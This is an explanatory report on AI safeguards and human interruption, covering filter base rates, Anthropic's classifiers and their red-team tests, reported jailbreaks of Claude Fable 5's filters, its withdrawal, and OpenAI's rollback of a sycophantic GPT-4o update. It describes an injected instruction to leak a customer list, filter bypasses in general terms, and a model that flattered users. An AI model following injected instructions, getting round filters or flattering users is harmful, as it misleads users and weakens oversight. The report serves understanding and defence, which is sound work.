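# Safeguards and human interruption in deployed AI systems

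## What safeguards and stops do, and how each can fail

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) use safeguards, meaning anything they build around a system to prevent or limit harm from its use. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a rule that a clerk must approve a payment. A stop is an action, by a person or an automatic device, that halts all or part of a running system. Railways, factories and escalators had safeguards and stops long before chatbots existed, and a stop can fail in several ways even on the simplest of these machines.

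Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on the Boston area's MBTA transit network. The steps caught his clothing, tightening his shirt around his throat. A marked stop button was beside the escalator. Surveillance video described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

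The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, the rider ahead pressed the stop button within about two minutes, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) mentions only a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June accident in which passers-by also pressed the button and the trapped person was unhurt. These two outcomes don't prove that the campaign worked, since news of the death may have had the same effect. Training doesn't ensure that people intervene, either. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, but according to figures Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

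People can also press a stop button for no reason. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, did not publicise its buttons for years. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled on an escalator there too.

### One request and the safeguards it meets

AI systems usually have several safeguards, and a single request may pass through all of them. In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, and it can look up orders, send email and pay refunds. A customer sends it a message asking for refunds on forty orders, with a hidden instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outside address.

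The earliest safeguard is the model's training. Before the shop bought anything, the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, so it may decline to send the list. But training only makes a refusal more likely, and people keep finding wordings that get around it.

The shop can therefore put filters on either side of the model. These are usually classifiers, models that sort requests, outputs or actions into categories such as allowed and blocked. An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's output before it leaves the system. Both can miss disguised content. An input filter may pass a harmful instruction written in code or in a rare language, and an output filter may pass a harmful answer that looks harmless until the reader pieces it together.

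If the hidden instruction gets through, what happens next depends on the assistant's tools and permissions. A model can only produce a request to send an email, which ordinary software then carries out using the shop's account and passwords. Perez emphasizes this distinction because conventional measures work on the software whatever the model writes. If the assistant has no access to the full customer list, the theft fails. Restricting access also makes an agent less useful, since blocking it from the payment system prevents it from issuing refunds as well as stealing.

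The refunds are large, so the shop has a rule that a person must agree before the money moves. This is human approval, and its weak point is the person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and an employee who has clicked "approve" two hundred times this week has little reason to read the next case closely. (Deferral is a narrower arrangement, in which a case goes to a person because the system's own answer is too uncertain.)

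After that, monitoring software logs the agent's actions and looks for odd patterns, such as forty refunds to one account in an hour. A log can't prevent anything by itself, so somebody has to decide beforehand what evidence or signal is enough to justify a stop, called the trigger, and somebody or something has to act on it. Perez describes an assistant that drifts off its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify halting it.

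The stop and the rollback come last. Rollback means either replacing a released version with an earlier one or undoing changes a system has made. The shop may get its refunds back, but not a customer list that has already gone out.

Firms use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system cause harm, to find weaknesses in these protections before attackers do. Red-teaming finds only the attacks that the testers think of.

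Developers call the stacking of safeguards defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows the usual picture of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If two filters each miss a tenth of attacks and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a hundredth. If the same attacks fool both, together they still miss a tenth. Filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks, and a reviewer who checks less carefully because the filter raised no flag adds less protection than an independent check would. There is little evidence from real use, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes in its summary of the report's 2026 edition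 that current measures do not reliably prevent harm.

### Pausing, redirecting, stopping, reversing

Specialists call an agent interruptible if people can safely intervene at any point in its work and the agent cannot tamper with the means of intervening. People can intervene without ending the whole task. Pausing holds the agent where it is, with the option of letting it continue. Redirecting changes what the agent is doing without ending its task, as when the shop tells its assistant to carry on with the refunds but leave the email alone. Stopping ends all or part of the activity. Reversing undoes what the agent has already done, though often only partly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

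Halting a system can itself do harm. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system has halted and neither it nor the halt causes further harm. An escalator reaches a safe state almost at once, because people can still walk on it when it stops. A chemical plant takes longer because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and simply cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, sensors, control logic and valves automatically take the process to its safe state when a reading crosses a limit. In a common design, loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state, so a broken wire leads to a shutdown.

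A system may also leave its safe state after it has been stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes that had been set could not hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, its electrical breakers. Shutting down the burning engine was sensible, but it also cut off the air supply that kept the parked train in place. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

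Stopping software partway through a task can also cause problems. If the shop halts its assistant after the seventeenth of forty refunds, its accounts may no longer match its bank records, and emails already in the queue will still go out. The shop also needs a fallback, such as a weaker model or a person, to take over when the main system is blocked or stopped. If it has let its refunds staff go, it has nobody to take over, and it loses more money every hour the assistant is stopped.

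### Four questions about any stop

Perez, who also examined about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, argues that talk of a "kill switch" obscures most of what matters, and divides the problem into four questions: what people can stop and how, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The comparison below shows how the answers grow more complicated from one technology to the next. In it, the "deployer" is the organisation that puts the system into use.

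| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The whole process, but only in stages | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Parts of the system; others may keep running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators; regulators and courts by order | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part |
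| What evidence is enough? | A hazard in plain sight | Readings past limits that standards set in advance | Signals that rulebooks define for each role | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the system may corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | That of certified experts and officials | That of passengers and staff | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

Permission and knowledge are separate questions, because the person who sees a danger may not be allowed to stop the system. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. This gives weight to what a worker who smells gas knows, even though that worker doesn't control the valves. In Perez's example from the home, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the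 only person in the room is a child who can see the danger but has no account.

A stop can also work as designed and fail the people who called for it. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who may keep going to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

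The AI column may be too pessimistic about a model that runs on one company's machines. In September 2026 Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quoted Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, on what a local cutoff involves: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, though stopping AI on a global scale would be close to impossible. He also doubted that firms would use a switch they had, since they would lose money and fall behind competitors. Better hardware doesn't remove that worry, because it is about who decides to shut a system down.

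### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

A classifier that triggers a safeguard can miss a harmful case and let it through, or raise a false alarm by blocking or flagging a harmless one. It typically gives each case a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

How many of a filter's flags are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The filter will catch 9 or 10 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

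If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful cases the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless cases it flags, the correct share of all flags is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if *f* is small. If the same filter screens a million requests of which 10,000 are harmful, it catches 9,500 and raises 990 false alarms, so about 91% of its flags are correct. A figure for its accuracy therefore means little without the base rate, which operators can only estimate because the harmful requests it misses are not flagged and so can't be counted.

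If every flag blocks a request, the system refuses about 1,000 people with harmless requests to stop 9 or 10 harmful ones. That is one harmless request in a thousand, and whether it is acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would accept it to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent rude language. The false alarms may also do real damage if the people refused are mostly nurses asking about overdoses. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 100 and catches to 8, about 7% of flags would be correct, but the system would miss one or two more harmful requests.

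If every flag goes to a reviewer, fewer harmless users need to be refused, but reading 1,010 flags at three minutes each takes about fifty hours. Only about one flag in 106 is a harmful request, and a run of 100 flags has a nearly 40% chance of containing none. Reviewers in that position learn to expect false alarms. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem, condensate collecting in a pipe, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

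Review also takes time. If the service holds requests until they are reviewed, many harmless users have to wait. If it answers first and reviews later, the reviewer can still close an account or warn someone, but the user may already have received a harmful answer.

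## Filtering dangerous requests: the classifiers around Claude

Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, calls its filters constitutional classifiers. It has described in detail how they work and how well they withstood attacks. Their first purpose was to keep Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worried less about a single bad answer than about a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need reliable help with almost all of them. The researchers illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed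 answers for all of ten steps is 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real ones aren't, and an attacker who can keep trying will do better.

### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that divides a subject into allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed side includes listing common medications, describing household chemicals and explaining school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the classifier would refuse too many harmless chemistry questions.

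A classifier learns from examples, so the researchers had a language model without refusal training write requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised some in ways that attackers use. Another model generated new attacks, and contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. When a new danger turns up, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

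The finished filter has two classifiers, each a language model retrained for the job. The input classifier reads the request before Claude answers it. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after every token this classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software cuts the answer off. Users expect text to appear immediately, so the classifier can't wait for the complete answer, even though that would be easier to judge. Text that has already appeared stays on the screen, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

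### The first tests

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues put prototype classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tuned them to favor safety over convenience. Through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, they invited 405 people to extract answers to ten weapons questions, for up to $15,000 a report. About 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that the testers' self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate.

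The testers filed 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unfiltered model gives, but none answered all ten at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. One report seemed at first to show complete success, but the cause was a mistake in the software around the classifiers.

The researchers then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Refusal training alone made very little difference, with about 16% of the prompts succeeding against a model without it and 14% against a Claude model with it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

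The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service. The team therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers, a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and limited it to chemical weapons. They tested it with thousands of automatically generated attacks, disguised in ways that they had kept out of its training. Under 5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 86% against Claude without the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

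These two sets of figures come from different versions of the filter and are easy to confuse. People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to sell, while the version practical enough to deploy was tested with automated attacks.

A later test suggests that the difference mattered. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the same two-classifier design around a newer Claude model and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Testers found four ways to get all the target questions answered with at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The questions and the model had also changed, so the thresholds may not fully explain the result.

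### A light check on everything, a heavier one on what it flags

The older filter used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one that evaluates each answer together with its request. The new classifier held up better under attack but took 50% more computing to run, so they put a lighter check in front of it. This check screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the full classifier, which determines whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing and the user never notices it, so the developer can set the first threshold low and flag many exchanges.

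In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and a probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that indicates whether the content looks harmful. Claude computes the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

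A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give that sentence an intermediate score. The researchers avoided this by giving most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score was highest, so it could give a harmless opening a low score until something worse followed. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

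When the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the system decides whether to block it using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). The probe and the classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, so they are less likely to miss the same attacks. The probe probably picks up different signals because it reads Claude's internal numbers, while the classifier reads the text.

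In the comparison of the four designs below, a "serious bypass" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
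| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In 2025, the older design added about 24% to the cost of running Claude. If that figure still holds, the new design adds less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. Those 500 include both false alarms and any harmful requests.

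The new architecture accounts for little of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The final version is probably more secure than the older design. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious bypass, after 30 hours. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four serious bypasses in that many attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The four designs also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the results much.

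### A weaker model instead of a refusal

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a new way of handling flagged requests with its new model, Claude Fable 5. When a filter flags a request, the software passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was much stronger than earlier public models in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic wanted to sell it to everyone without giving attackers those capabilities. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

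The classifiers also cover a much wider range of requests than before. Earlier ones blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5's diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave the example of predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its newest models do this better than specialised protein models, without being trained for it. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

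Diversion makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This made such broad filters tolerable. They acted in just under 5% of sessions at launch, which can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, because one session may contain many requests. The arrangement limited cyberattack skills as intended. In the model's technical report, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while the same model without the filters scored far higher.

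Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the filters removed, and at first it went to cyber-defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic planned a separate tier for selected biologists, with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on. These tiers are needed because a defender and an attacker may type the same request. In biology, scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the microbe they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that reads only the text can't reliably establish who is asking or why, so Anthropic checks the customer instead. The vetting is therefore also a safeguard, and a customer who passes it dishonestly gets past the filter without any technical trick.

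### Whom the filters caught by mistake

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch, knowing this would frustrate biologists, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote its rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. By August, this had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about their lab results or studying for an exam benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

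AI researchers objected to a different restriction, a hidden limit at launch on Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that the limit affected 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later decided to make it visible, and quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned of more false alarms while the classifiers were being refined. A hidden limit does more damage than an ordinary false alarm because the user mistakes a weakened answer for the model's best and has no reason to look elsewhere.

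Programming performance also suffered. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September 2026 alongside Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The effect can be larger where no fallback takes over. On a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the filters intervened. Software firms that build on Claude have to switch the fallback on themselves.

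paddo raises a less obvious problem with diversion. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break happened on the fallback model. Diversion caps what an attacker can gain at the weaker model's level, but the attacker is then dealing with a model that may be easier to manipulate.

Blocks have since fallen twice more. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool with Fable 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further drop of about 55% with Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, with blocks down 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these measurements were comparable, cybersecurity blocks would now be at about 16% of their level at launch, and biology blocks at about 9%. The measurements come from different mixes of products, so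 the true figures may differ noticeably.

A developer can reduce blocks by allowing more kinds of requests or by raising the threshold for blocking, so fewer blocks don't necessarily mean a more accurate filter. Part of the September drop came from a rule change, when Anthropic began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities while still forbidding it to write the code that exploits them. The new rule may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws in order to fix them. To judge the classifier's accuracy, one would also need to know how many harmful requests it now misses. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

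Access to the restricted tier is now easier to get but still requires an application. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply through two verification programmes. For everyone else, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Penetration testing, in which a firm hires people to break into its own systems, is still blocked, as is most biological research.

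The gap between the tiers also changes over time. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, the restricted model Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that two months later Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Security teams now also need verification to use the advanced cyber skills of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

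### What a thousand hours of testing can establish

Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity filters and found no general bypass. If such testers find bypasses at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After 1,000 hours without a bypass, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time put in 333 hours in less than a week. The result is therefore compatible with a filter that a small, determined group could defeat within days, even if the group were no better than the testers.

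Hours of testing give evidence only about attackers with skill, tools and motivation similar to the testers', and some attackers will be better. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a general bypass for Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts against the filter that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, without getting answers to all eight questions at close to full detail. Experts working outside the reward programme then found general bypasses for that filter, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

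Payment also affects the results. In the 2025 test, people earned a reward for answers with half the normal detail and had little reason to push further, whereas a state weapons programme would have reason to. The results depend on the choice of questions too, since only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than thirty contained one to the easiest. Some high scores may have overstated the danger, because the automated grader had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions.

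The tests were also harsher than real life in other ways. Sharma and colleagues described the filter's design to the testers and told them which of their answers had passed, information that a novice trying to build a weapon would not have. Red-teaming also works well for narrow questions. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published bypass techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. This result is good evidence about those techniques but only weak evidence about new ones.

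Test results also go out of date because Anthropic keeps changing the filters. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a US government order over a reported bypass led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic changed the filters again in August, September and November. Each change may close some gaps and open others, so hours spent testing an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, added automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a bypass of the most serious kind.

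Anthropic thinks stopping every general bypass is probably impossible. It aims to make each one so slow and expensive to find that the company can notice the attempt and act before anyone uses the bypass widely. This is a more realistic standard than an unbeatable filter, but it depends on monitoring. Some attacks only become visible across many requests, so Anthropic began requiring that customers' conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days. Some businesses objected, and the company is now introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure, where by default the customer does any human review.

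### When the model leaves the building

All of these filters run on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

The developer can, for instance, leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data, so that the protection doesn't depend on a filter an attacker could switch off or get around. This may not remove the skill entirely, because a strong general model can pick up abilities nobody trained it for, as Anthropic's newest models did with virus shells.

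Any skill the model does lose is unavailable to defenders as well as attackers, and the developer can't restore it for a vetted hospital or bank by changing a setting, as Anthropic can with Mythos. People who have the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material the developer left out. If someone finds a dangerous use for published weights, the developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the existing copies or protect them all overnight with a retrained classifier.

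## Withdrawing a released model: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 ran on servers controlled by their developers or the developers' cloud partners, so both models could be withdrawn after release. OpenAI withdrew an updated version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update had made it flatter people. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to the model.

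### GPT-4o: five days in April

The GPT-4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, software scores the model's answers using a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people often use to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

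Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand felt this one was "slightly off".

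Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal chat channel specifically to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Managers gave more weight to the update's good metrics than to the testers' doubts.

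OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the update was a failure.

Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This was a quick way to redirect the model because it only required changing text, not replacing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who claimed to have extracted the earlier instructions found a line telling the model to "try to match the user's vibe". New instructions couldn't undo the model's training, so on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company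 wanted to keep the service stable.

ChatGPT kept working during the rollback, and users got the older model automatically. That model, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had this fault, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming. The rollback also did nothing about advice that people had already received.

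### Why the ratings looked good

Staged release means giving a new version to a few people, watching what happens, and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's user trial and two-day rollout were both stages. Starting small limits how many people a fault can reach, but only if the developer measures something that would reveal it. OpenAI's trial measured approval and usage.

An average can hide a serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people try an update, 5,500 of them prefer it to the old version, and it encourages 20 of them to stop taking a medicine they need. Those 20 people barely affect the 55% preference for the update, and some of them may even have given the answer a thumbs-up because it was what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the same rate, a million of them would be encouraged to stop taking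 a medicine they need.

The trial also wasn't an independent check on the training, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and the update had trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on approval even if its answers haven't improved. OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The trial would record that a person enjoyed an answer, but not whether they regretted acting on it a month later.

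OpenAI then committed to treating invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. It also promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

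These rules give testers more say, but OpenAI didn't specify how strong their doubts must be to outweigh good numbers. The company was also still trying to increase usage. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

### Fable 5: from release to removal

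Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could recognise GPT-4o's flattery, but few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read the report that started the case against Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

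Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filters and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

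Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government cited a "national security threat", gave no details, and allowed 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters. According to that source, the models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30.

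At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m., it had switched off both models for everyone.

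### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. He didn't explain what made the restrictions necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

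Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a fuller account that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the next day. According to Sacks, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and a trusted partner had shown that someone could bypass them. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down. Amodei refused, and officials "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could not be serious. Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

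The news outlet Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the bypass.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. In the examples it had seen, the model was asked to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Because no safeguard in the industry stops every such bypass, Anthropic thought recalling models on this standard would halt new releases everywhere. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

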